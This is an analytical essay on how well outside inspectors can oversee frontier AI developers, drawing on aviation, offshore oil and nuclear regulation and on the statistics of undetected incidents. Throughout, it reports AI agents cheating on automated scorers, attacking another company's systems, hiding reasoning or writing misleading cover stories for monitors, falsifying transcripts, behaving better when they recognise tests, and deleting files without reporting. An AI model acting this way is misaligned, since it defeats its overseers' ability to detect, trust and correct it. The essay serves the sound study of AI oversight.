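In November OpenAI began a more formal arrangement, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations whose staff would work with the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies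 the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo's terms are better in one respect than METR's were in August. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

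OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the new programme fell far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it did not meet the promise but welcomed it because nobody had forced OpenAI to act. OpenAI had also published principles for outside assessors in September, which set conditions that included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers often accept such delays, but a delay can keep other developers from learning of a fault they share.

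### How much more do developers know?

The METR investigation suggests that skilled outsiders can understand a great deal once they have the records. Until it came out, most people believed the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. The investigators found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and that most were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI drew partly on this work for its own report.

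OpenAI's advantage was mainly its access to information. Its staff knew how the main model had been trained, which the investigators were not allowed to study. But OpenAI did not know everything an inspector might want to ask about. It had failed for days to notice that its own agents were attacking another company.

Giving inspectors more access will not reveal facts that developers cannot see either. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for whoever is monitoring them. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. These were small, obvious experiments, but if models learn to do this well, developers and inspectors will both be reading false records.

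### Boeing and the 737 MAX

For decades, aviation inspectors have depended on the companies they inspect. US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers, partly because the agency could never hire enough engineers to check everything itself. By the time of the Boeing 737 MAX, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw a unit of about 1,500 Boeing employees that could approve much of the company's work on the FAA's behalf.

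The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. At first MCAS could move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, where it could move the tail by 2.5 degrees on the reading of a single sensor. FAA test pilots knew of the change, but the Transportation Department's inspector general later found that key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not. The FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual and certified the aircraft in March 2017.

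In October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The aircraft crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing 189 people. An FAA analysis then estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157.

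Indonesia's investigators blamed the first crash on a combination of design, certification, maintenance and crew actions. The US House Transportation Committee blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its management's lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". An international panel of regulators found that the FAA had not known enough about how MCAS worked, and saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did the agency's work. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

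A separate committee appointed by the transportation secretary defended delegation as effective. The safety record gives that view some support. US passenger airlines had no crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025, and manufacturers did delegated certification work throughout those years. The FAA also understood aircraft technology well, but it lacked an accurate account of one change to one system and was relying on the company to provide it.

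### The Deepwater Horizon

Offshore oil is closer to AI in one respect, because the technology advanced faster than its regulator's ability to oversee it. During the 1990s companies began drilling in much deeper water, while the Minerals Management Service, the federal agency responsible for offshore safety, had trouble getting the money and expertise to keep up. By 2010 it had about 55 inspectors for roughly 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. The agency also collected billions of dollars a year in payments from oil companies, so more drilling meant more revenue for the government.

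On 1 April 2010 the agency inspected the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP, and found no violations. On 16 April BP asked the agency to approve a procedure for temporarily closing the well, and the agency approved it the same day. The procedure included a "negative pressure test", in which the crew lowers the pressure inside a well to check whether oil or gas leaks in. Federal rules did not require the test or explain how to carry it out.

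The crew ran the test on 20 April and saw pressure readings that should have warned them of a leak. They persuaded themselves that the well was sealed and began pumping in seawater to replace the heavy drilling fluid that held back the oil and gas. Gas rose to the rig and exploded, killing 11 people. Oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days.

A presidential commission blamed the Deepwater Horizon blowout on poor management at BP and its contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. It also blamed the regulator, which lacked the authority, resources and technical expertise to oversee them and had put raising revenue ahead of safety. The government later split the agency, separating safety inspection from leasing and revenue collection.

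Both disasters show that other industries have known more than their inspectors, which weakens the claim that this gap sets AI apart. That is little reassurance, because the gap contributed to both disasters and governments narrowed it only afterwards. Deepwater drilling also took more than a decade to get far ahead of its regulator, while a frontier AI developer may replace its leading model several times in one year.

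### What might close the gap?

Having very few companies to inspect makes it easier to decide where to send inspectors, but does not reduce what they have to examine. Defenders of AI inspection point out that a regulator could station someone at every frontier developer with a fraction of the NRC's staff, and that these inspectors could get to know each company well. But a single company can do an enormous amount at once. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in the set of experiments that led to the Hugging Face attack.

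Government evaluators already test some of the leading models, and AISI's network tests show that they can discover important things. METR has also worked with several companies' internal models, so unreleased systems are not entirely hidden from outsiders. But this access depends on the developers' consent. They can decline the next request, and they approved what METR could disclose from its first assessment. The EU AI Office can demand information and impose fines, but its small staff also has to enforce other parts of the AI Act.

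Inspectors could also use AI to deal with the volume of material, as METR did. If each of the 1,300 transcripts held a million tokens (word fragments), or about 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about six days for each transcript and more than 30 years of work for the whole set. Many were several times longer than a million tokens. METR said the investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI.

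The help was unreliable. One of METR's AI agents overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it. METR's agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One did not make clear that an attempt to insert malicious code under an innocent description was deceptive.

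They all ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign of deliberate falsehoods in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have caught them. OpenAI supplied the model and set the limit on how fast the investigators could use it, which it raised tenfold between the first visit and the last. An inspector with its own computing budget could repeat the analysis with another company's model and compare the results. This would make the inspector less dependent on the company under inspection, though two models trained by similar methods may well miss the same things. The developer would also have to let a competitor's model read its confidential records, unless the inspector could run that model on a secure machine of its own.

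## Does an absence of incidents show safety or missed detection?

Suppose an inspector spends a year at an AI developer and nobody reports an incident. Either the developer is running its models safely, or people missed what went wrong. How far the quiet year should reassure the inspector depends on three numbers: the number of real incidents per year (*r*), the length of time in years (*t*), and the *detection rate* (*d*), which is the share of real incidents that someone notices and recognises as incidents. If everyone who recognises an incident reports it, the expected number of reports is *r* × *d* × *t*. If incidents also happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of no reports at all is

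exp(−*rdt*).

Suppose a system is either safe and has no incidents, or unsafe and averages three a year, and an inspector initially thinks the two equally likely. A safe system is certain to go a year with no noticed incidents. If people notice every incident, an unsafe system has a probability of exp(−3), or about 5%, of doing the same. After such a year, the inspector's probability that the system is unsafe falls from 50% to 0.05/(1 + 0.05), or about 5%. But if people notice only one incident in five, the probability of an unsafe system having no noticed incidents rises to exp(−0.6), or about 55%. The inspector's probability that the system is unsafe then falls only to 0.55/1.55, or about 35%.

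| Detection rate | Probability "unsafe" after 1 quiet year | After 2 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 0.2% | almost 0 |
| 50% | 18% | 5% | 0.06% |
| 20% | 35% | 23% | 5% |
| 5% | 46% | 43% | 32% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If monitoring detects 20% of incidents, five years without a detected incident provide as much evidence of safety as one such year would under perfect detection. Most models stay at the frontier for far less than five years.

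Inspectors rarely know the detection rate. If it is equally likely to be 100% or 20%, there is still a 23% chance that the system is unsafe after a year with no detected incidents. If the system is unsafe, the detection rate is about 11 times as likely to be 20% as 100%. An inspector who is still worried after such a year should therefore worry mainly that incidents are being missed.

Three incidents a year is also a high rate. A disaster that happens once a century on average has about a 99% chance of not happening in a given year, so even with perfect detection, a year without one should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk. Vigilance institutions therefore also need evidence from tests and near misses.

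### The rule of three

Testers usually count trials instead of years. If each trial fails with probability *p*, all *n* trials succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the "rule of three".

Surgeons needed reminding of the rule of three in the 1990s, when many were reporting no complications from new keyhole operations. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule for any series of more than 30 operations. A surgeon with no serious complications in 100 operations can't claim a rate of zero, because a true rate of 3% would still produce that record about one time in 20.

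If an AI agent completes 3,000 test tasks without entering any system it had no permission to enter, the upper limit on its failure rate is one in 1,000 tasks. If customers give the agent a million similar tasks a day, the test result is compatible with up to 1,000 break-ins a day.

The rule assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only a share *d*, the limit rises to 3/(*nd*), so at a detection rate of 20% the same 3,000 tasks rule out only rates above one in 200. When a medical study finds no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about burglaries. If 99% of a city's residents report none, burglary is probably rare there, but the same answer from only 10% is much weaker evidence.

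Treating the upper limit on a hazard's rate as an estimate of that rate can make a hazard that has never been observed look more likely than one that has. If testers try one hazard 30 times without a failure, its upper limit is 10%. If another causes 50 failures in 1,000 trials, its limit is about 6.5%, so an inspector who ranks hazards by their upper limits would rank it lower. Drug regulators face the same problem. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, their guidance prefers the rule of three to counts of voluntary reports for side effects that appear only after a drug goes on sale, but this can make some of them look more common than they are. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using everything known about a hazard and keeping the whole range of plausible rates, because a cautious upper limit can backfire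 in later calculations.

### A million years of testing

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in ten billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a single failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years, and that one failure would give them only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

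Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The remaining bugs are hard to find because each causes a failure so rarely. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

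Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone should believe after a long run without failures. For a person who starts with no opinion about a program, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours after *t₀* hours without a failure is

*t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*).

A thousand clean hours of testing therefore give even odds of another thousand, and even odds of a billion clean hours would require a billion hours of clean testing first. Someone who wants even odds of a million clean hours after testing for only a thousand must have been almost that confident before testing began.

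That belief needs a basis, and a company might point to its earlier products. But on similar assumptions, *n* successes in *n* attempts give a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next attempt will succeed. For a developer that has released ten models safely, the probability that the eleventh is safe would be 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that it is unsafe. Littlewood and Strigini think even this estimate is probably optimistic, because it treats every product as a repeat of the same experiment.

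Engineers have largely accepted these limits. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability. Under British nuclear guidelines, designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more reliability had to get it from a separate backup system.

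AI developers can test many more copies of a system than Butler and Finelli expected. They thought cost would rarely allow more than ten, whereas OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in a single set of experiments. A million copies would accumulate ten billion hours of testing in about 14 months, which is longer than many models stay at the frontier but no longer absurd. Computing power may therefore matter less than judging correctly whether each agent failed and making the tests resemble real use.

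### When conditions change

All these calculations assume that the failure rate stays the same. Butler and Finelli point out that if it changes over time, testers must estimate it separately for each period, which takes even more testing. Littlewood and Strigini add that a program's reliability depends on where it is used. The same operating system may be much more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no method for predicting one from the other. With frontier AI, both the program and the setting change, so each new model makes the existing record less useful.

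A small change in working conditions can have a large effect on AI agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which here means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments used 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated if they saw that the teammate's work had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's work, 34% still cheated.

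A developer that tested these agents one at a time could have compiled an honest, nearly clean record that was still a poor guide to how they behave in teams. Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see its neighbours' work. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

A test without failures is also weaker evidence of safety when failures can spread between agents. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 agents in 40 groups of 250 and sees no failures. If the agents fail independently, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate. But if one agent's failure always spreads to its whole group, the developer has effectively run only 40 trials, and the limit is 7.5%. Real agents fall between these extremes, so an inspector should ask how many separate groups a test had as well as how many agents.

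### Estimating what everyone missed

Comparing two independent reviews of the same records can help estimate how many incidents both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 incidents and another finds 30, with 12 on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 40, or 30%. If the second reviewer also found 30% of all incidents, there were about 100 in total. The two lists together contain 58 different incidents, so both reviewers missed about 42.

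Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals, and health researchers use it to find missing records. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* compares official death records with church records. It estimates the number of cases missing from both lists as *bc*/*a*, where *a* is the number on both lists and *b* and *c* are the numbers on only one. In the example, that is 28 × 18/12 = 42 missed incidents. *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses a version for small samples, which for the example gives a total of 97 incidents, with a 95% interval from about 65 to 129. The interval is wide, but even its lower end is above the 58 incidents the reviewers found.

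The method also estimates detection rates, which the inspector in the opening example lacked. The first reviewer catches about 40% of incidents, the second 30%, and the two together 58%. But the method works only if the reviewers' lists overlap. If both reviewers find nothing, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and they learn nothing about how good they are at finding incidents.

The estimate also depends on the reviewers' independence. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, which covers deaths at work in Norway, describes how independence can fail. When the police and the labour inspectorate know about a death, they may tell the doctor who examines the body that it was work-related, so the same deaths tend to appear in several registers. The overlap makes the registers look more complete than they are, and the estimate comes out too low.

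Shared blind spots also make the estimate too low. Suppose that, besides the 100 incidents in the example, another 100 left no trace in the records that both reviewers read. Both reviewers would miss these, so their lists would still contain 40 and 30 incidents with 12 in common, and they would still estimate 100, half the true number. AI reviewers are likely to share blind spots because they often depend on records from the same developer and may use the same model to read them. If two reviewers instead divide the records between them, they will find few incidents in common and overestimate the total.

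Two lists alone aren't enough to show how much they depend on each other, so *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three sources. For AI, the most useful third source would probably be a record the developer doesn't control, such as Hugging Face's own logs of the July 2026 attack.

A collection of known incidents is also weak evidence about well-hidden ones. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes cases in which agents overstepped their instructions or deceived users. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had applied it. This is encouraging evidence that routine monitoring would catch a lot of misbehaviour. But if an agent had erased the evidence, the case would probably be missing from the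 collection.

### When a model recognises a test

Researchers have found that frontier models can often tell a test from ordinary use. Some models remark in their written reasoning that a situation looks artificial, and some behave better when they identify a situation as a test. This makes a clean test record weaker evidence of safety than the number of tests suggests. Suppose a model passes all 3,000 tests, but recognises 90% of them and always behaves well in those. Only the other 300 show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, so the upper limit on its failure rate in that case is one in 100 rather than one in 1,000.

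Detection may be poorest for the most dangerous models. A model with no tendency to misbehave will act the same whether or not it recognises a test. But a model with goals its developer would reject has a reason to pass the tests, and a more capable model is likely to be better at recognising them. In the opening example, an inspector who expected to catch none of an unsafe system's incidents would still put the chance that it is unsafe at 50%, however many years passed without a detected incident.

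Nobody knows how often current models behave well in tests because they recognise them as tests. A model may recognise a test without acting differently. It can also mistake a real setting for a test, as Anthropic's Mythos 5 did when it took the live internet for a simulation. Models also misbehave in tests that are barely disguised. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that all five models it analysed sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tasks, in which a model must find a hidden string of characters without breaking certain rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the highest rate at 14.1%, for GPT-5.4. The lowest was 7.8%, for Claude Mythos Preview, according to a Chinese news report, 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*.

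In one case, a mistake in AISI's setup made a task impossible to solve. The model being tested kept looking for a way around the problem and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's test systems. This set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI said it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

Asking the models about their behaviour did not reliably reveal cheating, because they did not consistently admit to it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. AISI used another AI model to search the records for cheating and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds, because this monitor may miss some cases. AISI estimated how many by checking the monitor against examples that people had found by hand. This sensible check can't measure how often the monitor misses cheating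 that people also overlook.

AISI also reviews records by hand before it publishes capability results, and it says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated them. But it would say the same if its reviewers had missed such cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly warns that its own counts of cheating are detections by its current tool, not absolute claims about any model.

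### What active measurement finds

An inspector can avoid waiting for reports by setting up situations where agents can cheat and counting how often they do. The security startup Gray Swan published such measurements in December 2026 in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds figures for other models and some details of the method.

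| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The tasks resemble ordinary office and programming work. In one, someone asked an agent to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A real company might discover such a deletion days later and blame a person or a faulty disk.

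The small differences in the table may be due to chance. For Claude Opus 5.5, the 95% interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to that of OpenAI's models or to that of Gemini 4 Neon. But the largest differences are far too big to be due to chance, and nobody could have learned of them by comparing how many incidents each company had announced. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

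Rates like these can also help a company judge whether it is missing incidents. Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 tasks a month and the agent cheats in 4.1% of them, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in the tests. The company should expect 41 cases. If its staff report none, they probably notice at most about 7% of the cheating, by the rule of three applied to those 41 cases. But the agent may well cheat less in the company's work than in Gray Swan's scenarios, which would also explain the lack of reports. The company could test its detection by planting some known failures and counting how many its staff catch. Until it does, its empty incident log is not good evidence that the agent never cheats.

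### Near misses that reassure people

People also draw the wrong conclusions from events they do notice. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission failed. Much of the difference between the near miss and the failure was luck, but participants judged the manager by the result.

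Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses affect later decisions. They gave participants data about failures, and one group also read about earlier near misses. People in that group tended to feel safer and choose the riskier option.

A near miss can justify some reassurance. If a backup pump works each time the main pump fails, that is evidence that the backup is reliable. But a few escapes are weak evidence that a kind of event is less dangerous than people thought. If one in five such events causes harm, the chance of three in a row causing none is 0.8³, or about 51%. Three events in a short time may also mean that they happen more often than anyone expected, which is a reason to be more worried.

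How people describe a near miss seems to affect how they respond to the risk. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin on hazards such as hurricanes. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to take precautions. When an AI developer stops an agent just before it does damage, the developer's staff can truthfully write either that the monitoring worked or that only one safeguard was left. The second description is more likely to keep readers alert.

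### Disasters that leave no observers

Some disasters would leave nobody to record them. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that historical records therefore understate the risk of events that can wipe out humanity, such as the largest asteroid impacts. ("Anthropic" here refers to the effect of observers' existence on what they can observe, and has nothing to do with the AI company.)

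Imagine 1,000 worlds like Earth, each with a 50% chance of suffering a certain catastrophe. It strikes 500 of them and kills everyone on 90% of those, so 50 of the stricken worlds survive. With the 500 that escaped, 550 worlds still have historians. Only 50 of these, or 9%, have the catastrophe in their records, although the true chance was 50%. In general, if *P* is the chance of the catastrophe and *Q* the chance that it kills everyone, the records understate the risk by a factor of

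(1 − *PQ*)/(1 − *Q*).

In the example the factor is 5.5, and it grows without limit as *Q* approaches 1. If a type of catastrophe always kills everyone, no surviving world will have a record of one, however common they are.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the claim that this biases our estimates. One way to understand the objection is to count survival as evidence too. The chance that a world has both living historians and a clean record is 1 − *P*, whatever the value of *Q*, which is the same as the chance of a clean record for an event that kills nobody. On this view, historians can learn from a clean record in the usual way. The argument for a bias treats the historians' existence as given before any evidence comes in. Philosophers disagree about which approach is right.

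The dispute makes little difference to how we interpret the AI incidents counted so far, because none came close to killing everyone who could report it. It would matter more to an argument that AI will not cause human extinction because it hasn't done so yet. Near misses are useful evidence on that question because people survive to study them.

### When more reports are good news

Readers of incident counts can also mistake a rise in reports for a fall in safety. Suppose a company has ten incidents in a year and its staff notice 20% of them, which gives two reports. The next year it has only six incidents, but better monitoring catches 60% of them, so reports rise to between three and four. Reports have nearly doubled even though incidents fell by 40%.

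NASA's confidential reporting scheme for aviation received about 400 reports a month in its early years and now receives more than 8,000. Over the same decades, flying on US airlines became much safer. The scheme grew largely because more people came to know and trust it. If a regulator had counted each report against the industry, people would have had a reason to stop reporting.

The run of AI disclosures in the second half of 2026 is harder to interpret. Some of the increase is probably real, because agents did things that earlier, less capable ones could not have done. But companies were also looking harder for incidents after the attack on Hugging Face. A developer that published nothing in those months may have had safer models, or it may not have looked. If regulators or the press ranked companies by how few incidents they reported, companies could most easily improve their rank by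 looking less.

Severity can help show whether a rise in reported incidents comes from better reporting or worse behaviour. People tend to notice serious harm even when monitoring is poor, so better reporting should mostly add minor cases. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. An AI classifier rated about 41% of them as causing no real damage and 3.4% as severe. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without complaint, so the total can't give a failure rate. But the site also tracks the mix of severity from month to month. If the total rose mainly because of trivial complaints, better reporting or wider use would be a plausible explanation. A rise in severe cases would be much harder to explain by better reporting, though a large increase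 in use could still account for it.

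## Were nuclear power and aviation as stable as the argument supposes?

The case against transfer fairly describes today's reactors and airliners as changing little from year to year, unlike AI. But governments set up the institutions that oversee them when both technologies were new and changing quickly. Regulation may also have caused some of the later stability. Long stable periods bring a danger of their own, because people stop expecting trouble.

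### Reactors outgrew the experience with them

The first full-scale US nuclear power plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, opened in 1957 with a capacity of 60 megawatts. By the mid-1970s the largest new reactors exceeded 1,000 megawatts, which meant capacity had doubled about every four years.

The plants being ordered grew in size even faster than those in operation. The NRC's *The Formative Years of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1962*, part of an official history, describes how designs grew from 500 to 1,000 megawatts in the late 1960s, when operating experience came only from reactors of about 200 megawatts or less. Engineers called this "design by extrapolation". New Jersey's Oyster Creek plant, at 515 megawatts, was unusually large when a utility ordered it in 1963. By the time it started up in 1969, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power,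 had issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors.

The AEC could not keep up with its regulatory caseload, which grew by about 600% between 1965 and 1970. Its regulatory staff grew by about 50%, so each employee had nearly five times as much work. The average construction permit review lengthened from about one year to more than 18 months.

To make up for the missing experience, the AEC required backup equipment, assumed the worst probable conditions in any accident, and paid for experiments. At first it also relied on the containment building around a reactor to hold even if the core melted. In 1967 an expert committee concluded that a molten core in a large reactor might break through, so protecting the public came to depend on emergency cooling. In 1970 and 1971, researchers tested such cooling on a small model with an electrically heated core nine inches long. Steam pressure blocked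 the water, and about 90% of it flowed out through the simulated break without reaching the core.

The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, but nobody had expected the result. The AEC tried to keep the result quiet, even from its congressional oversight committee, and hurriedly issued interim limits. After 135 days of public hearings, it adopted a permanent rule that set the 2,200 °F limit on fuel cladding.

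The US therefore wrote some of its most important reactor rules while reactors were changing fast. This is evidence that a regulator can start work before a technology is stable, but it doesn't show how well the regulation worked. In 1956 the AEC's safety advisers warned that too little was known to be sure that Fermi 1, a reactor proposed near Detroit, could operate safely. The commissioners let construction begin anyway, on condition that the company resolve the doubts before operating the reactor. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

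Nuclear regulators also had more time than AI evaluators do. Oyster Creek took six years to go from order to operation, so a safety concern that arose in 1967 could still affect a plant ordered in 1963. AI evaluators may have only days with a model before release. The AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, about ten times as fast as reactor size did. Megawatts and task lengths measure different things, so the comparison is only rough.

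Uncertainty about the future is less distinctive of AI. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Röhrlich argues that nuclear energy's prospects looked as uncertain to the founders of the global nuclear order as AI's do to policymakers now. The founders took more than a decade after the Second World War to create the first international nuclear authority.

### The Comet

The British de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in May 1952. A year later one broke up in a storm near Calcutta, killing 43 people. In January 1954 another broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing 35. De Havilland modified every part that anyone thought was a likely cause, and flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later a third Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

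Investigators traced the Elba crash to metal fatigue. Each flight stretched the pressurised cabin slightly, and cracks grew from the corners of its squarish windows. De Havilland had tested a cabin for fatigue, and it lasted 16,000 pressurisations against a planned life of 10,000. But according to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, the company had earlier pumped the same cabin up to twice its normal pressure to prove its strength, which made the metal at the window corners more resistant to fatigue. The Comets that airlines flew never had this treatment. The two lost in 1954 had made only 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights.

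In July 1956 Britain began requiring manufacturers to run fatigue tests on a complete cabin they had not already used for strength tests, since the earlier tests could distort the results. AI evaluators face a similar problem when they test an early version of a model, because it may behave differently from the version that is released.

US rules took much longer to settle. The table draws on FAA's *Fuselage Structural Integrity Forum* (2011), a presentation on their history.

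| Accident | Later change in US rules |
|---|---|
| Comet losses, 1954 | 1956: manufacturers may rely on backup structure that carries the load if a part cracks, without a full-scale fatigue test |
| A Boeing 707 loses part of its tail, 1977 | 1978: the structure must stay strong enough for inspectors to find cracks before it fails |
| An Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 loses part of its cabin roof, 1988 | 1998: manufacturers must provide evidence from full-scale fatigue tests |
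| | 2011: manufacturers must set a limit on how long that evidence remains valid |

44 years passed between the Comet crashes and the US requirement for full-scale test evidence. Aviation could tolerate learning at this pace because each accident destroyed one aircraft. Metal also fatigues in the same way in every generation of airliner, so the lessons of the Comet helped the designers of all later jets. Learning from accidents would be a much worse method for AI if one accident could kill thousands of people, or if each generation of models failed for new reasons.

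### Did regulation slow the technology down?

Licensing makes it cheaper to repeat an approved design than to change it, because a company that repeats the design can reuse most of its safety analysis, while one that changes it has to do new work and wait for a review. If this is why reactors and airliners change slowly, then the stability that critics of transfer treat as a precondition for these safety institutions is partly a result of them. Boeing has kept updating the 737, first certified in 1967, partly to avoid the cost of getting a new type approved and retraining pilots, although the 737 MAX showed that an aircraft can change substantially and still be called a 737.

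US nuclear power fits this explanation less well. Utilities bought many different designs during the boom, and the NRC introduced its system for certifying standard designs in advance only in 1989. The fleet became stable largely because utilities stopped ordering reactors after 1978. Regulation, high interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand all contributed to the halt in orders.

Two plants in New England show how much had changed by then. Yankee Rowe took four years to go from applying for a construction permit to receiving an operating licence (1956 to 1960), while Seabrook took 17 (1973 to 1990). Yankee Rowe cost about $39 million for 175 megawatts, and Seabrook cost more than $6 billion for 1,150. Seabrook therefore cost about 23 times as much per megawatt, or roughly five times as much after general inflation. The NRC history attributes the contrast to a combination of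 technology, administration and politics. Massachusetts, for example, refused to help plan an evacuation around Seabrook.

The industry blamed the regulator, and in 1994 a report by the consulting firm Towers Perrin for the industry's trade association complained that the NRC was "pricing nuclear power out of the competitive energy marketplace". The NRC's chairman, Ivan Selin, partly agreed, and said the agency should look for places where it imposed more cost than health and safety justified. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes how a Republican Congress then targeted nuclear regulation, and *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, calls the 1990s the agency's "near-death experience". Slower nuclear construction also led to deaths, because many utilities burned coal instead and coal smoke kills people.

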